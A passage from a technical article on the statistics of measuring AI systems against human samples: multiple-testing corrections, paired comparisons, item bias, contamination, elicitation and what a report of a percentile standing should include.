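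The test often fails to confirm a true claim, though it rarely confirms a false one. The FDA, the US drug regulator, explains the problem in its guidance on trials that must succeed on several outcomes. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. With ten independent faculties at 80% each, the chance of passing all ten is 11%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about a 98% chance on each faculty.

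If each standing has a standard error of 8 points, roughly that of the invented reasoning study, a system needs a true standing of about 70% to have an 80% chance of passing in one faculty. To have an 80% chance of passing in all ten, it needs a true standing of about 79% in each, or about 70% in each if the evaluator collects roughly twice as much data.

The claim about the 99th percentile is even harder to establish. With the minimum sample of 299 people, the system has to beat everyone in the sample in every faculty. A system that truly outperforms 99.9% of people in each faculty has a 74% chance of doing this for one faculty and a 5% chance for ten independent ones.

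Researchers may compensate for the low power by allowing each test a higher error rate, as Rubin (2026) notes in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*. The argument for doing so is that the joint test is often much stricter than 5%. If two independent effects are both absent, two 5% tests will both give false positives only 0.25% of the time (*Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, 2021).

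The FDA rejects this remedy because it weakens the evidence for each outcome. This objection is even stronger for AI systems, whose abilities are often uneven. If a system were exactly at the median in all ten faculties and the errors were independent, the evaluator could allow a 74% error rate in each test and still make a false claim only 5% of the time. But a system that was excellent in nine faculties and exactly at the median in memory would then pass 74% of the time.

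### Below the median in at least one faculty

A claim of weakness has the opposite problem, because a chance result in any one of the ten faculties can produce it. If a system is exactly at the median in all ten, ten independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false weakness 40% of the time.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each faculty gets a 0.5% test instead of a 5% one. With a standard error of 8 points, an estimated standing must be below about 29% to count as a weakness, instead of 37%. The correction makes real weaknesses harder to find. If a system's true standing in memory were 25%, the evaluator would detect the weakness 71% of the time instead of 93%.

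Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. For ten faculties, the evaluator sorts the results from strongest to weakest evidence, tests the first at 5%/10, the second at 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Every faculty with a significant result before that point counts as a weakness.

Statisticians disagree about whether a claim about one named faculty needs a correction for multiple testing. Rubin argues that a claim about memory alone keeps its 5% error rate however many other tests the evaluator ran. Others object that a researcher who runs 20 independent tests and reports only the significant ones has up to a 64% chance of at least one false result. For a cognitive profile, the need for a correction should depend on why the evaluator singled out memory. The 5% rate is appropriate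 if they chose memory before seeing the results, but the claim needs the correction if they chose it because it had the lowest score, since any of the other nine faculties could have scored lowest instead.

The two tests may show neither that all ten of a system's faculties are above the median nor that any one is below it. In that case, the evaluator should report that the question is unresolved.

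### Intervals for the whole profile

If a profile reports independent 95% intervals for ten faculties, all ten contain their true values only 60% of the time. Someone who scans the profile for anything surprising therefore has a 40% chance of looking at one with at least one wrong interval. This doesn't affect someone who decided in advance to look only at reasoning, because that single interval still has a 5% error rate.

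Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true values in 95% of studies. With the Bonferroni correction for ten faculties, each 95% interval becomes a 99.5% interval, and the usual multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81. With eight tasks, the t multiplier rises from 2.365 to 4.03, and the invented system's interval for reasoning grows from 52%–90% to about 35%–96%. Most evaluators won't want to publish ten intervals that wide. They can instead publish the ordinary intervals, state that the 95% applies to each one separately, and use the joint tests for claims about several faculties.

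### The lowest of ten estimates

The lowest score in a profile is usually too low. Suppose a system is truly at the 60th percentile in each of ten faculties, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 8 points. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the lowest will be the one with the largest downward error. On average, the lowest of the ten is at about the 48th percentile and the highest at about the 72nd, so a flat profile appears to have a 24-point spread.

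At least one estimate falls below 50% in 67% of studies, so an evaluator who relied on the estimates alone would usually classify this system as having what Burnell and colleagues call "significant cognitive weaknesses". The table shows how the result changes with the standard error.

| Standard error | Average lowest estimate | At least one estimate below 50% | All ten lower bounds above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
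| 8 points | 48% | 67% of studies | under 0.01% of studies |
| 4 points | 54% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 points | 55% | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2 points | 57% | under 0.01% | over 99% |

These figures assume independent errors. If the errors for every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the lowest estimate would average 51% instead of 48%, and at least one estimate would fall below 50% in 42% of studies. Ten ordinary 95% intervals would all contain their true values 71% of the time instead of 60%. The chance of passing all ten tests, each with 80% power, would rise from 11% to 38%.

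In the invented study, the errors in the ten estimates are probably closer to independent. If the same 200 people took all ten suites, an unusually able sample would lower the system's standing in most faculties. But people contribute only 14% of the variance, and most of the rest comes from tasks, which differ between faculties. Sharing people would therefore produce a correlation of at most about 0.14. The correlation could be higher if composite faculties reused tasks from other suites, or if a single grader scored all ten.

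Errors shared across faculties make the differences between the system's standings more reliable but their overall level less reliable. If a grader favors the system in every faculty, that bias may push all ten standings above 50%, so their agreement would be weak evidence that any of them is right.

#### Partial pooling

Pulling the ten standings toward their average by partial pooling can remove many false peaks and dips. The evaluator compares the observed spread of the ten standings with the spread that error alone would produce:

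weight on a faculty's own result = (observed variance − error variance) / observed variance

Suppose the ten estimates average 60% and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The observed variance is 100, and the error variance is 8², or 64, so the weight is 0.36. A memory estimate of 45% moves up to about 55%, and a reasoning estimate of 75% moves down to about 65%. If the observed spread is no larger than error alone would produce, the weight is zero and every faculty gets the average. (Near 0% or 100%, the evaluator should do this in standard deviations from the human mean, because percentiles bunch up there.)

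Pooling also makes real weaknesses look smaller. If a system has a true score of 60% in nine faculties and 30% in memory, and the estimates are exactly right, pooling moves the memory estimate from 30% to about 49%. Ten faculties are also too few to estimate the weight well. In the example with a weight of 0.36, the data are compatible with any weight from 0 to about 0.8. Pooled estimates are useful for describing the general shape of a profile, but a search for weaknesses should use the original estimates and the corrected tests.

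### Two systems on the same items

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, which Arawjo warns does not show which system is better. Miller recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of the average difference. Equivalently:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

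Here r is the correlation between the two systems' item scores. If both systems tend to score low on the same items, r is positive and the standard error shrinks. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests.

Miller illustrates paired comparison with two fictional models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on the same 5,000 mathematics problems, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their 95% intervals overlap, since the first starts at 64.1% and the second ends at 64.4%. But if the models' scores on individual problems have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. This interval excludes zero, which is evidence that the first model is better. When two models have equal standard errors, their scores must differ by about 3.9 standard errors for the separate intervals not to overlap, while a paired comparison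 with a correlation of 0.5 can detect a difference of about 2 standard errors.

Pairing matters even more when there are few tasks. Suppose a second system takes the same reasoning suite and has task accuracies of 0.46, 0.47, 0.59, 0.69, 0.66, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.81. The first system is ahead on every task, by 1 to 9 points.

| | Mean | Standard deviation between tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
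| First system | 0.70 | 0.134 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| Second system | 0.65 | 0.135 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.025 to 0.075 |

The two systems' intervals overlap across most of their width, but the interval for the difference between their scores is well above zero. Eight tasks are therefore enough to rank these two systems, though not to place either one precisely relative to people. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.09 to 0.19, which includes zero.

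The gap in percentile standing is the share of people who score between the two systems. If the first outperforms 150 of the 200 adults and the second outperforms 120, the gap is 30 people, or 15% of the sample. Its interval is about 11% to 21%, counting only the uncertainty from which people were sampled.

#### Rankings of many systems

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in ten faculties takes 450 tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach by fitting one statistical model to all the systems' scores, with the paired test as a special case.

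*evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method to the published scores of nine older models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. It corrects for all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking, because a ranking orders every pair. Three of the eight adjacent pairs were not significantly different. The published totals do not show which questions each model got right, so *evalci* could not use a paired analysis, which might have separated more of the pairs.

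The claim that one system, named in advance, is better than every other also calls for an intersection-union test. The system must beat each of the others in a separate test at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Outside the human interval

El Assadi and colleagues used a simpler rule in HUME, which compares people with 13 text-embedding models. They calculated a 95% interval for human performance on each of 26 combinations of task and language, and called a model significantly different from people if its score fell outside it. The best model differed significantly in 14 of the 26, scoring higher than people in 12 and lower in 2.

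The rule treats the model's score as exact, although it comes from the same 20 to 50 items as the human score. Suppose a model and a person are equally able and their scores have equal standard errors. The model should then fall outside the person's interval 5% of the time, but it will do so only if the correlation between their errors happens to be 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, the rate is 17%, and with a correlation of 0.7 it is 1%.

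In spotting toxic comments, for example, people scored 73.3% on 45 items, with an interval from 59.0% to 84.0%. The best model scored 86.7%, which is above this interval, so the rule counts it as better. But the margin of error on the 13-point difference is about 16 points if the two sets of answers are uncorrelated and about 12 if their correlation is 0.5, so a paired analysis is needed to determine whether the model did better.

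Choosing the best of 13 models makes false alarms more likely. If all 13 were exactly as able as the person and every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best model would score above the interval about 17% of the time.

For clustering and reranking tasks with two annotators, El Assadi and colleagues used the range between the two people's scores as the interval and called it conservative. The range is closer to a 50% interval than a 95% one, because two randomly chosen people fall on opposite sides of the population median only half the time. It is also narrowest when the two happen to score alike, as on one reranking task where it ran only from 83.6% to 86.8%. Seven of the 14 significant results depend on such ranges.

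Some differences are large enough to hold up under a better test. On emotion classification, the best model scored 75.4% and people scored 45.8%, a clear difference even if the answers were unrelated. But the two annotators chose the same label only 52% of the time, and El Assadi and colleagues themselves suspect that the model was reproducing quirks of the answer key.

### Average person, most people or one person

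Even a correct interval for average human performance does not show how many people a system outperforms. If the invented study had tested 20,000 adults, the interval for their mean accuracy would run from 0.618 to 0.622. A system with an accuracy of 0.63 would be well above this interval but outperform only about 53% of people. The average can also be far from the typical person's score. If 80% of people scored 0.70 and 20% scored 0.30, the mean would again be 0.62, and a system that scored 0.66 would be above the mean but outperform only 20% of people.

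The table separates three questions about the invented system. For the third, suppose one of the adults scored 0.64 and the system's lead over this person has a standard deviation of 0.15 across tasks. The standard deviation of its lead over the average person is smaller, at 0.08, because individual strengths and weaknesses partly cancel in an average.

| Is the system better than... | What to calculate | Estimate | 95% interval |
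|---|---|---|---|
| the average person's score? | Lead over the human mean | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| most people? | Percentile standing | 75% | 52% to 90% |
| this particular person? | Paired difference on the same tasks | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.19 |

The answer to the first two questions is yes, but only by a narrow margin. The third remains open. An employer comparing a system with a particular employee would need to test both on many more tasks.

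"Most people" is also ambiguous when a claim covers ten faculties. A system at the median in all ten outperforms half of people in each, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the system would outperform only 0.1% of people in all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would outperform about 9%.

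## Errors that a confidence interval does not include

The interval for the invented system's standing, 52% to 90%, allows for chance in the choice of people, tasks and runs. It leaves out bias. The typical total error of an estimate includes both chance and bias:

typical total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

More data shrinks only the second term. Suppose a system is exactly as good at reasoning as the median adult, but some test items were in its training data, which raises its accuracy by 4 points. With the invented study's 8 tasks, 200 people and 5 runs, a test at the 5% level would wrongly place this system above the median about 30% of the time. With ten times as many of each, the standard error would fall from 3.1 points to 1.0, and the test would make this error 99% of the time.

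An unrepresentative human sample causes this kind of error, as the comparison with university students showed. The other main causes are in the tasks and in how the evaluator tests the system.

### Tasks that measure something else

A reasoning task with long passages also tests reading, and one about company accounts also tests knowledge of accounting. If a system reads better and knows more than most adults, its reasoning rank on such tasks will be too high. Its rank will be too low if the tasks also require something it does badly, such as interpreting a diagram or following a strict answer format.

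Many benchmark designers don't address this problem. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 21.1% of the benchmarks required output formats that can be difficult for models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of a civil service exam that is supposed to measure logical reasoning but also requires considerable competence in several other abilities.

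Even a correct answer may not come from the ability the task is meant to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles when given the grids as tables of numbers, while people who saw the grids as pictures solved 73%.

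The solvers also had to put their rules into words. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the numbers that stood for their colors, and removed the first two. That rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

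When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 solved only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. Accuracy therefore understated its grasp of the concepts, after overstating it in the other format. All three models date from 2025. The human figure of 7% is rough because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

Unintended rules don't matter for the score on these particular puzzles under Google DeepMind's protocol, which concerns what a system accomplishes and not how. But a claim about reasoning extends to other tasks, and a rule that depends on how someone numbered the colors will fail when the numbering changes.

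Bean and colleagues recommend testing the unwanted demands separately. If a reasoning item requires certain facts, the evaluator can first check whether the system knows them, then adjust the score for failures caused by missing knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check on the whole suite. Scores on tasks for the same ability should correlate with one another, and less strongly with scores on tasks for other abilities. If people's scores on the eight invented reasoning tasks correlated as strongly with a reading test as with each other, the suite might be measuring reading.

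### Items that work differently for people and systems

A task suite that measures reasoning well in people can measure something else in an AI system. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 students with six chatbots on a 22-item chemistry test. Average accuracy was similar, at 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots. But the students scored 92% and the chatbots 48% on an item that required reading a diagram of a solution, while the students scored 48% and the chatbots 98% on an item about the conservation of matter. The chatbots could have scored lower than the students overall on a test with more diagrams.

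NIST found that writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models, which may be another example. The median difficulty for the models was nearly the same under all three labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Only human results on the same questions could show which explanation is right.

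The test items that are harder for people can also be harder for models. On college algebra items, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) found a fairly strong correlation with human difficulty, 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4. Both models are old, and the correlation was lower for the stronger one.

#### Testing for differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people and systems of the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Zeinfeld and colleagues use the score on all the other items as the measure of ability, and fit this equation to each item:

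log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × R + β₂ × G + β₃ × R × G

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, R is the score on the other items, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If the item works the same way for both groups, β₂ and β₃ are zero. If β₂ is positive and β₃ is zero, chatbots have the same advantage at every level of ability. For example, a β₂ of 1.1 triples the odds of success, so a chatbot has a 75% chance where an equally able person has a 50% chance. If β₃ is not zero, the advantage changes with ability.

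The evaluator fits the equation with and without the two group terms, and flags the item if adding them improves the fit by a statistically significant amount and by at least a set minimum. This procedure flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 items on a university entrance exam. Some of the flagged items favored the chatbots and others favored the students.

To estimate the false alarm rate, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times. The procedure flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it wrongly flagged three items more than 10% of the time, and people's answers to all three had almost no correlation with the rest of their test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend applying the procedure only to items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.2.

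The chatbot data consisted of 20 runs from each of six chatbots, which the test treated as 120 separate test-takers, so the results are weaker evidence about chatbots in general than data from 120 different chatbots would be. A more basic limitation is that the test compares each item with the others, so it cannot detect an advantage that is the same on every item.

The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* explains that DIF is a necessary but not a sufficient condition for item bias, so a flagged item may still be valid. Systems may do badly on an item because they lack part of the faculty being tested, and deleting all such items would raise their standing by hiding that weakness. Subject experts should look for the cause before the evaluator deletes any item.

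*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana et al., 2026) tested three models on an English translation of an unpublished Italian physics test. One item used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 got the item wrong 97% of the time, although 87% of students had answered it correctly. When the researchers replaced this faulty wording with "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time.

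On another item, GPT-5.2 misread a drawing and failed all 30 attempts, while about 84% of students succeeded. That item belongs in the test only if the claim covers reasoning from pictures, not just from text.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) takes the stricter position that nobody can interpret a model's score on a psychological test as they would a person's without first showing that the test measures the same trait in both. This is a strong objection to saying that a system has more reasoning ability than 75% of adults, but a weaker one to saying that it scored higher than 75% of them on these tasks.

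### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The system can then recall answers that people have to work out, so its estimated standing relative to people is too high.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for direct evidence in four public base models, which are language models without the further training that makes them assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a question and checked whether it reproduced other questions and answers from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA. Counting every reproduced item as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost 1.3 to 5.0 points.

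The adjusted scores could be too low, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them, or too high, because a model may have trained on items that it did not reproduce. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) similarly notes that some of the inflation remains if the detector used to filter out contaminated items misses any of them.

Reworded copies are harder to detect and can affect more than the copied items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded items from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They mixed the copies into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how often such copies occur naturally. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. They also found reworded copies of coding problems in real training data, and no standard filter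 removed more than 6.5% of them.

Keeping a test private may therefore not be enough if its items closely resemble published ones. But Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of MuSR itself in the training data they searched, so the experiment shows how contamination could affect a score without showing that it has.

An evaluator can check for contamination by writing fresh versions of the items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at 89 coding tasks, but in only 68.0% after changes to the requirements or the starting code. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new versions were harder. Testing people on both versions would help separate the two causes. If the system's accuracy fell by 6 points and people's by 2, about 4 points of the system's drop could be due to contamination.

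Another check for contamination is to compare public and private items, as METR did with its tasks. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) built this comparison into their benchmark of 615 public and 205 private problems. All 820 were private when they tested the first models, so those results show how the two sets compare without contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers never get access to the test data in the program NIST launched in July 2026, so it doesn't need such a comparison.

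### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a system to show what it can do, through its instructions, its tools and the amount of computation it may use. Poor elicitation makes the estimate of a system's standing too low. On the physics test, GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with its reasoning mode off and 85% to 86% with it on. Patel and colleagues found that settings such as the reasoning budget mattered at least as much as the choice between model families. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the test setup as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

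An evaluator can check for poor elicitation by improving the instructions and raising the computing budget until the score stops rising. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes such experiments in its guidance. Published budgets can be far below what is possible. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, ten times the typical published limit.

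The highest reasoning effort does not always give the best results. GPT-5.2 did worse on two of the physics items at high effort than at medium. The evaluator should choose the setup on separate practice items, because choosing the one that scores best on the test itself would bias the result upward. If the system gets extra tools, the human participants should get them too, as Burnell and colleagues require.

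### Ceilings and faulty items

A test cannot separate people or systems that all get the highest score. Suppose a system and 20% of adults answer every item in an easy suite correctly. The system's standing is 80% if ties don't count and 90% if half of them do. These figures are the same whether the system barely managed a perfect score or is far better than everyone. Testing more people would make the estimate of the 20% more precise, but it would not show where the system ranks among the adults with perfect scores.

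The strongest systems of 2026 score at or near the maximum on several hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. A better system could score at most two points higher on the first and no higher on the second.

The usual confidence interval for accuracy does not show when a test is too easy to distinguish the strongest people and systems, because it gets narrower as scores approach 100%. By contrast, the intervals for METR's time horizons widened as the test began to run out of tasks that were hard for the best systems. For an accuracy test, the evaluator should check how many people and systems score near the maximum, and add harder items if many do.

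Faulty items lower the highest score a system can reach. If 2% of the items have a wrong answer key, a perfect system scores about 98%. Faulty items also affect the scores of systems well below that maximum. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a test of office tasks, and GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%. The paper changed the answers or wording of 8% of the tasks, and corrections to data and grading brought the affected share to about 14%.

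When people answer the same faulty items as the system, their scores fall too, so the system's standing relative to them changes less than its accuracy. Stronger test-takers lose the most points, because weaker ones would have failed some of those items anyway.

### Putting a range on the bias

Evaluators can allow for bias with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result for every bias within a stated range. Alternatively, they can use a prior distribution to specify how likely each size of bias is, then combine the bias with the random errors.

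For example, suppose fresh items suggest that contamination raised the invented system's accuracy by 0 to 4 points. Trial runs with better instructions suggest that poor elicitation lowered it by 0 to 3 points. The interval for the system's lead over the average person was 0.006 to 0.154. The sensitivity analysis subtracts the largest upward bias from the lower end and adds the largest downward bias to the upper end:

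0.006 − 0.04 = −0.034 and 0.154 + 0.03 = 0.184

These leads correspond to standings of 39% and 94%. The same method gives the bias needed to overturn a conclusion. The 95% lower bound on the system's standing, about 57%, corresponds to a lead of 2.1 points, so the claim that the system is above the median fails if the net upward bias is more than 2.1 points, or about 8 of the 400 items.

For the prior, suppose the evaluator expects contamination to have added 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and poor elicitation to have removed 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The expected net bias is 0.5 points upward, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 points. The lead falls from 0.08 to 0.075, and its standard error becomes:

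√(0.0313² + 0.0125²) = 0.0337

The estimated standing is then 73%, with an interval from 48% to 90%. The table compares both methods with ignoring bias, for the original study and for one with ten times as many people, tasks and runs.

| Treatment of bias | Original study | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 52% to 90% | 69% to 80% |
| Prior distribution | 48% to 90% | 64% to 81% |
| Sensitivity range | 39% to 94% | 57% to 86% |

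In the original study, random error is so large that including the prior barely changes the interval. In the bigger study, bias accounts for most of the width of the interval computed with the prior. Even with unlimited data, the sensitivity range would run from 63% to 82%.

The main advantage of a sensitivity analysis is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide which biases are likely. A reader who thinks contamination could have added 10 points can redo the subtraction. The disadvantage is that each end of the range assumes an extreme combination of biases. The upper end above assumes no contamination and the worst possible elicitation.

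A prior allows biases in opposite directions to partly cancel, and it produces a single interval. But it requires more assumptions, and the test results cannot correct those assumptions because the results would look the same whether the system's lead came from ability or contamination. An evaluator who expected 4 points of contamination, with a standard deviation of 2, would get an interval of 39% to 89% from the same data.

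Both methods are often criticized because their ranges depend on judgment. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, counting reproduced items as wrong lowered the four models' averages by 1.3 to 16.6 points, so a developer could defend a small allowance and a critic a large one. Leaving bias out is also a judgment, since it assumes that the bias is exactly zero, which is usually less plausible. This reliance on judgment is a good reason to base each range on a check, such as fresh items or trial runs, and to fix the method for setting it before anyone has seen the system's standing.

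Poor construct validity is the hardest bias to express as a range in points, because often no check measures its size, and an invented range would only look precise. If the evaluator suspects that the eight tasks depend heavily on reading, it is better to narrow the claim from "reasoning" to "reasoning about written problems".

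## How to report the estimate and its interval

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The figure doesn't cover more recent work or benchmarks that companies publish themselves. It is also approximate, because reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across all the review questions.

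Companies have begun adding error bars to their charts, but readers often cannot tell what the bars mean. Arawjo describes several cases in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Scale AI gives averages with an unlabelled plus-or-minus figure, which its full leaderboard calls only a "range". Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Anthropic describes some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could mean either standard errors or confidence intervals. Sampling within problems keeps the set of problems fixed, so these bars probably cover only the variation between attempts. The only 95% intervals Arawjo came across were METR's.

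Other basic information is often missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, their database lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, though some of these settings may appear in the original documents. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organization had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. A confidence interval from one organization's data would not account for these differences between organizations.

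### Standard errors and confidence intervals in charts

Arawjo objects to error bars of one standard error because readers treat them as almost certain to contain the true value, but they contain it only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is almost twice as wide.

In the invented study, an error bar of one standard error on each side that allowed for people, tasks and runs would extend from 66% to 82%. With only eight tasks, such a bar would contain the true standing about 65% of the time. The 95% interval that allows only for people extends from 69% to 80%. The two would look much the same on an unlabelled chart, despite their different confidence levels and sources of error.

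There is a reasonable case for reporting standard errors, because readers can convert them to other confidence levels and combine them with other errors. The US standards agency's draft guidance accepts either standard errors or intervals, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

A gap between two error bars showing 95% intervals is too strict a test of whether the systems differ. Arawjo notes that two such bars just touch at a p-value of about 0.006. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good. Looking for a gap between bars of one standard error is too lenient, since they just touch at a p-value of about 0.16. Bars showing 83% intervals would touch at the conventional 0.05, but only for independent results with equal standard errors, and readers would probably mistake them for 95% intervals.

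For a percentile, a 95% interval is better than a standard error because it can show that the uncertainty is greater on one side of the estimate. The invented interval extends 23 points below the estimate and 15 above it. A reader given only the standard error of about 8 points would calculate a range of 59% to 91% and conclude that the system was well above the median. The evaluator should plot the 95% interval, label it, and put the standard errors in a table.

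Even a well-labelled bar suggests a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which people drew more accurate conclusions from bars that faded at the ends. Arawjo's version is solid across the 95% interval and fades toward the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. For the invented system, the bar would be solid from 52% to 90%, with fainter color out to 40% and 94% and almost none beyond 23% and 98%. Readers could then see that the median is unlikely but still possible.

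### What a report needs

Two sets of guidance each cover part of what a percentile report needs. The first is NIST's draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST released it in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's advice on statistics. It identifies two sources of random variation, the system's own randomness and the choice of test items, but does not include the human sample. It also warns that prompt format and the test environment can add error that the analysis leaves out.

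The second set of guidance, Crawford, Garthwaite and Slick's standards for psychological tests, does cover uncertainty from the human sample. They ask test publishers to give an interval for each percentile, but these intervals treat the test as fixed, so they leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The following list combines both sets and adds what the calculations for the invented study required.

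1. The claim and the population. The invented system is at the 75th percentile among adults with upper secondary education and the 58th among university students, so "75th percentile" means little without the population. The evaluator should also specify whether the claim is about these tasks or about reasoning tasks in general.

2. The definition of the percentile. This includes how ties count and whether the system's score is a single attempt or an average. On a ten-item test, the treatment of ties alone moved the invented system's standing by more than 20 points.

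3. The numbers of people, tasks, items, prompts, runs and graders. "400 items" could mean 8 tasks or 400, and the first gives a much wider interval. Bean and colleagues also ask evaluators to justify the sample size by showing that it can detect the differences of interest.

4. How the evaluator chose the people and tasks. Readers need to know about recruitment, pay, time limits, exclusions and dropout, as well as who wrote the tasks and which ones they rejected. Only 17.1% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling of items, so readers should not assume it.

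5. The type of interval and its level. A bare "±5" could be a standard error, a 95% margin or the range of several runs.

6. What the calculation varied and what it held fixed. An interval that holds the tasks fixed can be correct, but only for a narrower claim. NIST similarly recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind their statistical model.

7. The contribution of each source of error. Readers can use it to judge whether more people, tasks or runs would settle the question, and to recalculate the interval if they think one source is too small.

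8. Known biases that the interval leaves out, each with a range if a check supports one and a plain description if not.

9. The system, its software and tools, the version of the test, and the dates. A score of "0.994 on MATH" for GPT-5, an example from Reuel and colleagues, turns out to be accuracy on MATH-500, one of several versions of that benchmark. If evaluators refined the prompts or scoring rules, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

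10. Data that let others recompute the interval. For the invented study, this is a table with 205 rows, one for each person and run, and 400 columns labelled by task. The evaluator can publish these scores without names and keep the items private.

Item-level scores also reveal differences that an average hides. Princeton University researchers point out that two systems with the same accuracy may fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. Transcripts can reveal still more. In the researchers' tests of customer-service agents, transcripts showed that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not show. But transcripts also expose the test items, so the evaluator of a private test may have to share the transcripts only with an independent auditor.

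A long list of items to report takes work to complete. Bean and colleagues suggest attaching a completed checklist to each paper, with an explanation for every skipped item. Reuel and colleagues object that filling in forms duplicates work and that few evaluators have adopted them, so their software fills in most fields from existing records. That works for settings such as temperature, but software can't recover the number of people who dropped out if nobody recorded it.

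### Which interval to give, and how to round it

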